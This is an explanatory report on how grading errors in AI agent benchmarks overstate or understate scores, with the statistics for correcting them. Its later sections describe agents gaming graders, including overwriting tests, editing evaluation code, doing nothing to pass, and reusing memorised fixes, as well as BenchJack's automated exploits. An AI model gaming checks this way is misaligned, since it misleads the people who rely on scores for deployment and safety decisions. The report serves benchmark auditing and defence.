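# Do errors in AI agent benchmarks cancel out? Overstated and understated scores

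## How an agent benchmark produces a score, and how the score goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and takes many steps to finish a task. An agent benchmark is a set of such tasks. A grader marks each run pass or fail, or in some benchmarks gives it a partial score, and the headline score is usually the percentage of runs that pass. The grader may be a set of software tests, a script that inspects the final state of a machine, a comparison with a known answer, a second language model, or a person. Companies publish these scores when they release a model. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company also uses such scores to inform its decisions about deployment and safety.

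A *false pass* is a run that the grader marks as a success although the work does not meet the stated standard of correctness. It raises the score. A *false fail* is a run that the grader marks as a failure although the work was correct, and it lowers the score. Tasks can also be faulty, in which case even careful grading reveals little about the agent. The *true success rate* is the share of runs that would pass if every task and mark were sound. The *net bias* is the reported score minus the true success rate, in percentage points. It is positive if the score overstates the agent's success and negative if the score understates it.

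The two kinds of error may sometimes cancel, but nothing in the way people build benchmarks ensures that they will. Following a single task through helps show why.

### One coding task, from instruction to mark

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned the history of 12 open-source Python projects into 2,294 tasks. On GitHub, the site that hosts these projects, a user who finds a bug files an *issue*. A programmer with a fix submits a *pull request*, a set of code changes, which the project's maintainers merge if they are satisfied. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix, and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

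One task comes from SymPy, an algebra library. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The agent receives the report and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It must return a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

The harness is the software that runs the agent, supplies its tools and environment, and collects its work for grading. Once the agent has written its patch, the harness restores the old codebase, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the patch and runs the tests. Some of these, called fail-to-pass tests, failed before the original fix and passed after it. For `kernS`, the fail-to-pass test checks that the function returns the right expression for the input in the report. Others, called pass-to-pass tests, passed both before and after the fix, and they check that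 the patch hasn't broken the rest of the code. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. All of them must pass, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old feature gets the same score as an empty file. A test missing from the results counts as failed, and so does a patch that the harness cannot apply after one automatic attempt to repair its format.

This works well for `kernS`, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives as an example of a sound task. The announcement presents a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened. It also describes a task that is nearly impossible to pass. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that the library ignored a `copy` option and asked whether they had missed something. The programmers who handled the issue decided to retire the option, and the hidden test requires a warning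 in the exact words they settled on in a discussion that the agent never sees. An agent that makes the option work fails the test, even though it has done what the issue seems to ask for.

The problem arises because programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define what every acceptable solution has in common. OpenAI makes this point about the tests in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark of the same design.

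### How other benchmarks grade

Web benchmarks mix several methods. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) checks written answers by exact match, by the presence of a required phrase or by a language model's judgement, and uses a program to inspect the site when the task was to change something. For desktop work, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has a script for each of 369 tasks that examines the files and settings the agent leaves behind. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) applies dense checks of the same kind to much longer workflows. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service, with a language model playing the customer. Its grader compares the company's database at the end with a goal state and searches the agent's replies for required strings.

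Each method makes a different kind of error. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. A check of the final state accepts any way of reaching that state, even a forbidden one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can process a return without the customer's explicit consent, which the company's policy forbids, and still leave the database in the state the grader checks for.

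### Where the faults arise, and which way they push

Several groups have tried to classify these faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for benchmark builders, separates two questions: whether only an agent with the intended ability can do the task, and whether the score shows that the agent did it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces a verdict through the stages that produce it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by whether they inflate or deflate the score. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026), which repaired a benchmark of data-engineering tasks, also provides useful cases. The table groups examples from these papers by where the fault occurs and whether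 it raises or lowers the score.

| Place of the fault | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instructions omit something the tests require (OpenAI); no reasonable reading of the task yields the reference answer (Zanoli and colleagues) | The request is impossible by design, and an agent that does nothing passes (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Environment | A CAPTCHA blocks a web search; a task about battery level runs on a machine with no battery data (Dong and colleagues) | The project's history still contains the later fix (Kirgis and colleagues); correct answers remain in the machine's memory (Zhu and colleagues) |
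| Harness | The agent lacks a tool it needs, or gets conflicting instructions (Kirgis and colleagues) | The agent can edit the evaluation code so that it reports success (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Grader | The script rejects a right value in another format (Zanoli and colleagues) | The tests cover too little, and an incomplete fix passes (OpenAI) |

Whether some of these cases count as faults depends on what the score is claimed to measure. For example, a limit on how much text an agent may process will cut some runs short, which distorts the score if it is supposed to measure the agent's general ability. But as Kirgis and colleagues observe, if the benchmark claims only to measure how a given model performs within that limit, the score is correct, though it may not hold under other conditions.

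The agent that encountered the CAPTCHA had a *broken task*, one whose instructions, tests or environment are faulty, so that the mark does not show whether the work was done. This was not a false fail, because the agent produced no correct work for a grader to misjudge. Dong and colleagues rightly count the two separately, because they have different remedies. An evaluator can correct a false fail by marking the same work again, but a broken task must be repaired and rerun before anyone knows how the agent would have done.

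Some broken tasks are *unsolvable*, meaning that no legitimate solution can pass them except by luck or prior knowledge of the hidden tests, but others are not. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and reports that the best score on the benchmark's public tasks has reached 80.3%. If every broken task were unsolvable, an honest score could not be much above 70%. If OpenAI's estimate is right, the leading model passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. The tests for those tasks may have been too lax, or the model may have guessed well or seen the answers. We can't tell which from the number of broken tasks alone, so we also can't tell whether they raise or lower the score.

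### One fault, both directions

A single fault can even raise and lower scores at the same time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, in which the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the instructions. If a programmer solves the problem correctly without a function of that name, the tests stop with an import error before they examine the solution.

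Jimenez and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They removed tasks whose tests, run before the fix, produced the errors typical of a missing name, because names are arbitrary and a human developer could not guess them either. The `get_annotation` task produces such an error but is still in the benchmark.

A model may pass a task because it has read the original fix. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions do not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was introduced around Django 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. An equally skilled agent without this prior knowledge would very probably have failed.

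The test therefore gives false fails to honest solvers and a pass to a model that remembers the answer. That pass may not be false. The model's patch may be good code, and the model might also have passed a fair version of the task, in which case its own score is right and only the comparison with other models is wrong. Whether the pass is false depends on what a pass is supposed to certify.

### Three standards of correctness

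The least demanding standard is that the work meets the written instructions. The scikit-learn agent that made the `copy` option work arguably meets this standard, and so does the model that remembered `edit_only`. The customer-service agent that skipped the confirmation does not, because the policy was part of its instructions.

A stricter standard also requires the agent to show the intended skill by permitted means. Under this standard, a pass obtained through a *shortcut*, a way to pass without doing the intended work, is false even when the result is flawless. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a procedure for applying such a standard, in which a judge decides whether the awarded score still supports the intended claim about capability. In its example of an unsupported claim, the agent retrieves the project's own patch on a benchmark meant to test independent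 repair.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a leaked answer will not carry over to a different setting. They are responding to some people's objection that an agent clever enough to find the answer has shown something worth knowing. Their argument seems right for leaked answers, but it is less decisive where the rules were vague. If nobody told the agent to stay out of the project's history, it may have looked there just as a working programmer might well have done, and reasonable auditors will disagree about how to score the result.

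Another standard is whether the work would be usable in practice. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review agents' patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for their inconsistency. Some of the rejected patches did not work properly, but others were only badly written, and many of those would count as correct by either of the other standards. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as human contributors normally would.

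Whether a score is too high or too low overall can depend on the standard for success, even when the runs and the grader's marks stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader passes 60 runs out of 100. Three of the 60 don't meet the written instructions, but five of the 40 failed runs do. The true success rate is then 62%, and the score is two points too low. Suppose also that six more of the passing runs copied the original fix from the project's history. Anyone who wants evidence of skill will exclude those six, so the true rate becomes 56% and the score is four points too high. If the standard is instead what maintainers would accept, and they would accept only 30 of the passing patches and two of the wrongly failed ones, the true rate is 32% and the score is 28 points too high.

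Disagreement about standards affects failures as well as passes. When OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified, it discarded tasks with seriously underspecified instructions as unfair. Zanoli and colleagues deliberately left ambiguous descriptions in their repaired benchmark because they thought agents ought to cope with real-world uncertainty. Failing an agent for picking the wrong reading of a vague instruction is therefore unfair by the first standard but legitimate by the second.

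### What "false positive" means, and what there is to find out

Papers on benchmark errors use "false positive" in different senses. Zhu and colleagues use it for an undeserved pass. Zanoli and colleagues use "Evaluation False Positives" for the opposite, correct outputs that the grading script rejects. When OpenAI mentions a higher false-positive rate in its screening of SWE-bench, it is referring to sound tasks that the screening removed. The senses differ because a "positive" is whatever a procedure is meant to detect: a success, an error or a bad task. Anyone who adds up figures from these papers without checking the definitions can easily mistake errors that raise scores for errors that lower them, or the reverse. From here on, this report uses "false pass" and "false fail" instead, as defined at the outset.

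Given a fixed standard of correctness, false passes, false fails and broken tasks might balance out on average across benchmarks. Individual benchmarks could still be badly off, with one running ten points high and another ten points low, and the average doesn't help someone who chooses a coding agent from one or two scores. The balance may also change as models improve. A stronger model does more correct work that an over-strict test can reject, and it may also be better at finding shortcuts, so errors that cancel out for one generation of models may not cancel out for the next.

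## The arithmetic of opposing errors

The net bias in an agent's score is the reported score minus the true success rate. It equals the share of all runs that are false passes minus the share that are false fails. If a grader wrongly passes 12 runs in 100 and wrongly fails 4, the score is 8 points too high.

The 12 and the 4 may change when a better agent takes the same benchmark. How they change depends on which error rates stay the same.

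### Errors as a share of wrong and correct runs

One way to describe a grader is by how it treats wrong work and correct work. Let A be the share of wrong runs that it passes, and B the share of correct runs that it fails. Wrong runs make up 1 − T of the total and correct runs make up T, so

net bias = (1 − T)A − TB.

Suppose the grader passes 20% of wrong runs (A = 0.2) and fails 10% of correct ones (B = 0.1). If an agent's true success rate is 40%, then in every 100 runs the grader passes 12 of the 60 wrong ones and fails 4 of the 40 correct ones. The agent scores 48%, 8 points too high. If the true success rate is 90%, the grader passes 2 of the 10 wrong runs and fails 9 of the 90 correct ones, so the agent scores 83%, 7 points too low.

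The errors cancel exactly when T = A/(A + B), which is two-thirds here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same break-even point for language models that grade answers. In its example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any model above that.

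The break-even point depends only on the ratio of A to B. A grader with A = 0.02 and B = 0.01 also breaks even at two-thirds, though its bias is ten times smaller at every other true success rate. Fixed error rates also compress differences between agents, because each extra point of true success adds only 1 − A − B points to the score. In the example, a true improvement of 50 points, from 40% to 90%, raises the score by only 35 points.

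### Errors as a share of passes and failures

Auditors can't usually start from wrong and correct runs, because they don't yet know which are which. They start from the grader's verdicts. They review some passes and report the share, a, that did not deserve to pass, or they review some failures and report the share, b, that did not deserve to fail. In these terms,

net bias = Sa − (1 − S)b.

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an agent that scores 40% has 4 undeserved passes and 12 undeserved failures in every 100 runs, so its score is 8 points too low. An agent that scores 90% has 9 undeserved passes and 2 undeserved failures, so its score is 7 points too high. The errors cancel at S = b/(a + b), which is again two-thirds.

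| Rates that stay constant | True success rate | Score | False passes per 100 runs | False fails per 100 runs | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.2, B = 0.1 | 40% | 48% | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| A = 0.2, B = 0.1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| A = 0.2, B = 0.1 | 90% | 83% | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.2 | 48% | 40% | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.2 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.2 | 83% | 90% | 9 | 2 | +7 |

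If A and B stay constant, scores go from too high to too low as agents improve. If a and b stay constant, scores go from too low to too high. Both formulas are correct and give the same answer for any one set of runs. They conflict only when someone measures error rates on one agent and applies them to another.

The two sets of rates can't both stay constant, except by coincidence. If A and B are fixed as in the table, the undeserved share of passes falls from 25% to 2% as the agent improves, because there are fewer wrong runs to let through, while the undeserved share of failures rises from 8% to 53%. If a and b are fixed instead, the grader has to treat the two agents' work differently, passing 8% of the weaker agent's wrong runs but 53% of the stronger agent's.

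Holding A and B constant seems the better starting assumption. Lee and colleagues defend it by arguing that the same judge with the same prompt should treat correct and wrong answers as it did before. Holding a and b constant also has a specific problem, which Stoye (2020) points out for COVID-19 testing in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*. Anyone who assumes that a certain share of negative results are wrong has set a minimum infection rate before seeing any data. Similarly, b = 0.2 implies that an agent that passes nothing has a true success rate of 20%.

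Stoye's remedy is to work out what an assumption implies about the test. Other economists had assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. If 10% of tests came back positive, that assumption implied that the tests detected only 22% to 53% of infections, which Stoye considered far below any plausible range. Benchmark auditors can make the same check by converting a and b into A and B.

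But A and B may change too. A rises if a strong agent's mistakes are subtle enough to pass tests that catch a weak agent's, or if the agent is good at finding shortcuts. B may rise if the tasks that only strong agents can solve have the strictest tests. Stoye concedes something similar about medical tests, which may detect fewer infections among people without symptoms. The algebra alone therefore doesn't determine which way scores drift, and finding out requires comparing weaker and stronger agents on the same benchmark.

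### Unsolvable tasks

Unsolvable tasks need a separate term. Suppose that they make up a share u of the benchmark, and that the agent passes them with probability h, whether by luck, memory or a shortcut. To keep things simple, suppose also that grading is perfect on the other tasks, and that the unsolvable ones would be about as hard as the rest if someone repaired them. The score is then (1 − u)T + uh, so

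net bias = u(h − T).

If h is zero, the score is always too low, and the shortfall grows with the agent's ability. With u = 0.1, an agent with a true success rate of 40% loses 4 points, and one with a rate of 90% loses 9. Apart from lucky passes, no agent can legitimately score above 1 − u. Agents that approach this ceiling will appear to stop improving even if they haven't.

An agent that remembers the hidden tests or the original fixes can score above the ceiling that unsolvable tasks would otherwise set. If 30% of tasks are unsolvable and an agent can pass half of them from memory, its score is 3 points too high if its true success rate is 40%, and 12 points too low if it is 90%. A shortcut that works on every task, such as editing the evaluation code, raises the score to 100% whatever the agent's ability.

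A score above the ceiling proves that h is not zero, but a lower score doesn't show whether it is. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro would be above the ceiling if all the benchmark's broken tasks were unsolvable. If 30% of tasks are unsolvable, a score of 60% could come from an agent that has a true success rate of 86% and passes none of the unsolvable tasks, or from one that has a true success rate of 43% and has memorised the answer to every unsolvable task.

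For a benchmark with both kinds of fault, the formulas combine:

net bias = (1 − u)[(1 − T)A − TB] + u(h − T).

A test that rejects every correct solution counts toward either B or u, but not both. A few unsolvable tasks can lower the break-even point substantially. With A = 0.2, B = 0.1 and h = 0, making a tenth of the tasks unsolvable lowers it from 67% to 49%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% then scores 15 points too low instead of 7.

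### What a one-sided audit leaves open

A one-sided audit estimates a or b, but calculating the balance requires both. Manski and Molinari (2020) faced a similar problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. They knew little about people who had tested negative and less about untested people. They split the population by test result, used what they knew about each group, and let the unknown quantities take any value they could not rule out.

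The same method works for a benchmark. The true success rate consists of the deserved passes and the undeserved failures:

T = S(1 − a) + (1 − S)b.

If auditors have reviewed only failures, they know b, but a could be anything from 0 to 1. T then lies between (1 − S)b and S + (1 − S)b. Suppose an agent scores 70% and a fifth of its failures turn out to be undeserved. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 6% to 76%. The errors the auditors found lowered the score by 6 points, but the score could still be as much as 64 points too high.

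If the auditors had reviewed only passes and found a tenth of them undeserved, T would lie between 63% and 93%. This range is narrower because its width equals the share of runs in the group they did not sample from, and only 30% of the runs failed. Reviewing passes therefore narrows down the true success rate more than reviewing failures does when a benchmark's scores are high, and less when they are low.

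These are worst cases, and nobody seriously believes that every pass on a working benchmark might be false. If we make the modest assumption that a failed run is no more likely to be correct than a passed one, then b is at most 1 − a, and T lies between b and 1 − a.

Suppose an agent scores 60% and reviewers reject half of its passing runs, roughly the rate at which METR's maintainers rejected passing patches. Without the assumption, T could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so the score could be too high or too low. The assumption limits T to at most 50%, which means the score is at least 10 points too high. But it establishes the direction of the error only when reviewers find a high enough error rate. If they had rejected a tenth of the passes, T could still be as high as 90%. Under this assumption, a review of passes proves overstatement only if a exceeds 1 − S, and a review of failures proves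 understatement only if b exceeds S.

In medicine, *verification bias* arises when a patient's test result affects whether doctors carry out the definitive check. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that this bias makes a test look better at detecting disease than it is. Likewise, in a review of passes only, every correct run is one that the grader passed, so a careless auditor would calculate B as zero. According to the paper, statistical methods can correct for the bias once at least one patient with a negative result has had the definitive check. But in its simulations the standard methods were inadequate when there were few false negatives, so reviewing a handful of failed runs is unlikely to be enough.

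### Correcting the score

If A and B are known, the true success rate follows from the score:

T = (S − A)/(1 − A − B).

Rogan and Gladen (1978) gave this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, because the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease. The correction turns the table's score of 48% back into 40%, and 83% back into 90%.

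*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to HIV tests among pregnant people in East Africa. Of 225 people, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A validation study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave the right result for 96.9% of uninfected people. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of this uncertainty arises because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

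The correction fails when A + B = 1. The grader then passes wrong work at the same rate as correct work, so the score doesn't depend on how much of the agent's work is correct. When A + B is close to 1, small errors in estimating A and B cause large errors in T.

The correction can also give a negative rate, which is impossible, when the score is lower than A. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of nonexistent items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. This kind of correction also cannot recover defects from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a count, from an automated check on an AI agent that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects.

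A less obvious failure occurs when the error rates come from a different agent. Suppose that auditors study the agent in the first row of the table and find its 12 false passes and 4 false fails. A new, unaudited agent then scores 83%. Its true success rate is 90% if A and B carry over, but 64% if a and b do. Subtracting the first agent's net bias of 8 points gives 75%.

Lee and colleagues compare these three corrections. In their simulations, only Rogan and Gladen's remained accurate when the true success rate changed, but the simulations held A and B constant, as that correction assumes. It is safer to audit the new agent's own runs.

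Even when the rates carry over, the correction may not be worthwhile. The people who label examples to measure A and B could instead grade a random sample of runs, without using the automatic grader. Lee and colleagues work out when each method gives the more precise estimate. If A and B are equal, both must be below about 15% for the correction to have any chance of being more precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough.

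### More runs, and larger audits

Evaluators often run an agent several times on each task and report an average with an error bar. Averaging over runs reduces the uncertainty that comes from luck within a task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that it does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, and it has no effect on a consistent grading error. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a grader that checks answers about the capital of France by searching for the word "Paris". It will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

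Extra runs may even do harm by making a wrong score look precise. In simulations with 1,000 graded answers, Lee and colleagues found that the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of T.

A bad test stays the same from run to run, so grading errors cluster by task, which also limits what an audit can learn from repeated runs. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools. They measured the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. If grading errors clustered as strongly as the upper figure, 500 audited runs spread over 50 tasks would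 give only as much information as about 63 independent runs. At the lower figure, they would give as much as about 134. An audit with a fixed number of runs therefore learns more by covering more tasks, with fewer runs of each.

How many runs does a two-sided audit need? Give each audited run +1 if it is a false pass, −1 if it is a false fail and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers estimates the net bias. If f and g are the shares of all runs that are false passes and false fails, and the n audited runs are independent, the variance of the estimate is

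[f + g − (f − g)²]/n.

Suppose 6% of runs are false passes and 3% are false fails, so the score is 3 points too high. If an audit reviews 380 runs, the 95% margin of error on its estimate of that bias is also 3 points, and the audit has only about an even chance of showing that the bias is not zero. It needs about 780 runs for an 80% chance. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so an audit of that size would have to include repeated runs on some tasks. Auditors who care only about those 500 tasks can review runs on all of them, which leaves random variation between runs as the only sampling error. But they can't treat 780 runs on 500 tasks as 780 independent samples of coding work in general.

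Cancellation does not reduce the number of runs an audit needs, because the variance of the estimated net bias depends mainly on the total error f + g. If 5% of runs are false passes and another 5% are false fails, the net bias is zero, but estimating it to within 2 points takes about 960 runs. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* erred 8 times in one direction and 16 times in the other, for a net error of −4.0 points, which implies about 200 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −8.8 to +0.8 points, so even twice as many errors in one direction would not quite establish the sign of the net error.

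The auditors also make mistakes. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had investment bankers judge 2,464 criteria on agents' work, regardless of what the automatic graders had decided, so the check could find errors in both directions. Two bankers working independently agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. When experts disagree about one judgement in 13, a net bias of 2 or 3 points could easily come from the reviewers' own errors. The criteria also come from only 24 tasks, with one run each, so Dücker and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling tasks rather than individual criteria.

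### Why a zero average can still misrank models

If A and B are the same for every agent, and A + B is less than 1, grading errors shrink the expected gaps between agents but never reverse their expected order. That order can reverse only if the error rates differ between agents. For example, if two agents have true success rates of 60% and 66%, and grading errors add 4 points to the first score and subtract 4 from the second, the agents score 64% and 62%. The weaker agent then ranks first, even though the average bias is zero.

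*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case, though on exam questions rather than agent tasks. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a language-model judge underrated Gemma and overrated Qwen, placing Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan and Gladen's correction, with one set of error rates for both models, widened this false gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. For this judge, 1 − A − B was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than chance. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

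Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. This is good advice for reducing random error, but if the grader favours one model, a paired comparison gives a more precise estimate of a difference that is still biased.

### Multiplying the losses

Caban proposes a different way to combine errors, in which an evaluation gets three validity scores between 0 and 1, for its tasks, simulated users and grading, and its overall validity can be no greater than their product. An evaluation that loses 30%, 20% and 25% at these stages would keep at most 42% of its validity. Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and does not calculate a total for any real benchmark because no suitable measure of grading validity exists for the ones considered.

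The model cannot show whether errors cancel, because it ignores whether they raise or lower scores. Caban calculates task validity as one minus a published failure rate. For τ-bench, the failure rate is the 38% of airline tasks that an agent passed by doing nothing, which can make scores too high. For OSWorld, it is a 28% underestimate of performance on Chrome browser tasks, which makes scores too low. Both reduce validity, to 0.62 for τ-bench and 0.72 for OSWorld. For SWE-bench Verified, the rate is 41%, but this is the share of the leaderboard that changed after researchers added tests, rather than an error in any score.

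The model also ignores whether errors from simulated users raise or lower scores. Caban cites research in which simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Those errors could partly cancel in a benchmark that mixed the two kinds of task, but the model combines them into a single loss of validity.

Suppose lax tests add 10 points to a score and unsolvable tasks take 10 away. The net bias is zero, but multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 gives a validity of 0.81. That is 0.19 below 1, close to the total error of 20%, and for small errors the shortfall roughly equals the total error. The product may therefore reasonably indicate how far to trust individual verdicts. But it doesn't show the net bias, because a total error of 20% is compatible with any net bias from 20 points too low to 20 points too high.

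## Exploits built to test graders

Researchers can test a grader directly by giving it work they know is worthless. The true success rate is zero, so every pass is an error. Researchers have built agents that do nothing, list every possible answer or replace the tests, and some of these agents get excellent scores.

Such scores measure *possible inflation*, which is how far a score could rise above the true success rate because of flaws in the grader. *Realised inflation* is how far false passes have raised the scores that companies and leaderboards publish. Possible inflation can be large even if no agent has ever exploited the grader.

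### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, tests mainly for two properties. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the intended ability, so a task that leaves its answer where the agent can find it lacks this property. *Outcome validity* means that the grade correctly shows whether the agent solved the task, which isn't the case if the grader accepts an empty reply. The checklist also covers reporting, such as whether the builders publish the score of an agent that does nothing.

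Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, MLE-bench, Cybench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. The researchers also estimated the effect on scores for several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score | Unit |
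|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes | +38% | Points |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that outputs all the data passes | +40% | Points |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can replace the tests | +100% | Points |
| WebArena | Phrase matching and a language-model judge accept bad answers | +1.4% to +5.2% | Not specified, probably points |
| KernelBench | The test inputs vary too little | +31% | Not specified |
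| CVE-Bench | The grader credits commands that never ran | +32.5% | Not specified |
| CVE-Bench | The agent can trigger a success signal directly | +10% | Not specified |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | The grader relies on outdated page selectors | −28% | Points |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures come from agents that do no useful work. Some of τ-bench's simulated customers ask for things that company policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but ignoring the customer also leaves it unchanged. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, so an agent that does nothing gets those scores. An agent that outputs all the data also passes a few tasks that only require a certain phrase, which raises its scores to 40% and 9.6%. A capable agent that properly refuses most of the forbidden requests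 gains much less from this fault, because it has earned most of those passes.

SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark, kept its tests where the agent could overwrite them. An agent that did so would score 100% without solving any tasks. The paper's headline claim of errors of up to 100% "in relative terms" presumably refers to this case, since none of the reported score would be deserved.

The KernelBench figure is different because it measures inflation in real output. KernelBench tasks involve writing programs that run on graphics processors, and its tests use random inputs that always have the same shape and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write harsher tests, verified those tests by hand, and ran them on programs that another team had already generated and published. They found that KernelBench's own tests had overstated the share of correct programs in that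 set by 31%.

The checklist was tested as a repair tool on CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. According to the paper's abstract, the checklist "reduces performance overestimation by 33%". This figure appears to be the 32.5% in the table, rounded up. If so, it is the size of one overstatement that the repair removed, and it does not mean that two-thirds of the overstatement remained.

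OSWorld, by contrast, understated scores. Its scripts check live websites using selectors, short codes that identify an item on a web page. When those websites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section stopped working. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points on that section. But 13 out of 46 is 28%, so the estimate can be right only if UI-TARS would have passed all 13 tasks had they worked. An agent that would have passed half of them lost 14 points. Over all 369 OSWorld tasks, the 13 broken ones could lower a score by at most 3.5 points.

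A benchmark's checklist score doesn't show whether the benchmark overstates or understates agents' performance. The project page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench and OSWorld similar checklist scores, 65.4 and 64.3 out of 100, but the main fault found in τ-bench raises agents' scores and the main fault found in OSWorld lowers them.

Zhu and colleagues offer one formula that covers both directions, in a model report for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. If a share e of the reference queries is wrong and the score is S, they estimate the true success rate as e + (1 − 2e)S. This is the earlier formula for T with a and b both equal to e, so it assumes that passes and failures are equally likely to be undeserved. The errors then cancel at a score of 50%. With their value of 11.65% for e, the formula lowers a score of 70% to about 65%. The assumption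 is hard to defend. A wrong reference query will often cause correct work to fail, but it will let wrong work pass only if the agent's mistake gives the same result, so a score of 70% is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Automated search for exploits

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a program that automates the search for faults, which is slow by hand. BenchJack directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and build an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during an evaluation. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The flaws that most often made this possible were poor separation between agent and grader, and graders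 that relied on output the agent could alter.

The nine benchmarks include WebArena and OSWorld. WebArena's scores were inflated by at most 5.2% in one study and by close to 100 points in the other. OSWorld's Chrome tasks apparently understated a real agent's performance, yet an exploit could pass almost all of OSWorld's tasks. These results are compatible because BenchJack measured the highest score an attacker who knew the benchmark's code could obtain.

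Patches can quickly change that maximum. After three rounds of patching, BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the first patches blocked the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones that worked on much of each benchmark. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign, because the agent can still influence the environment where grading takes place.

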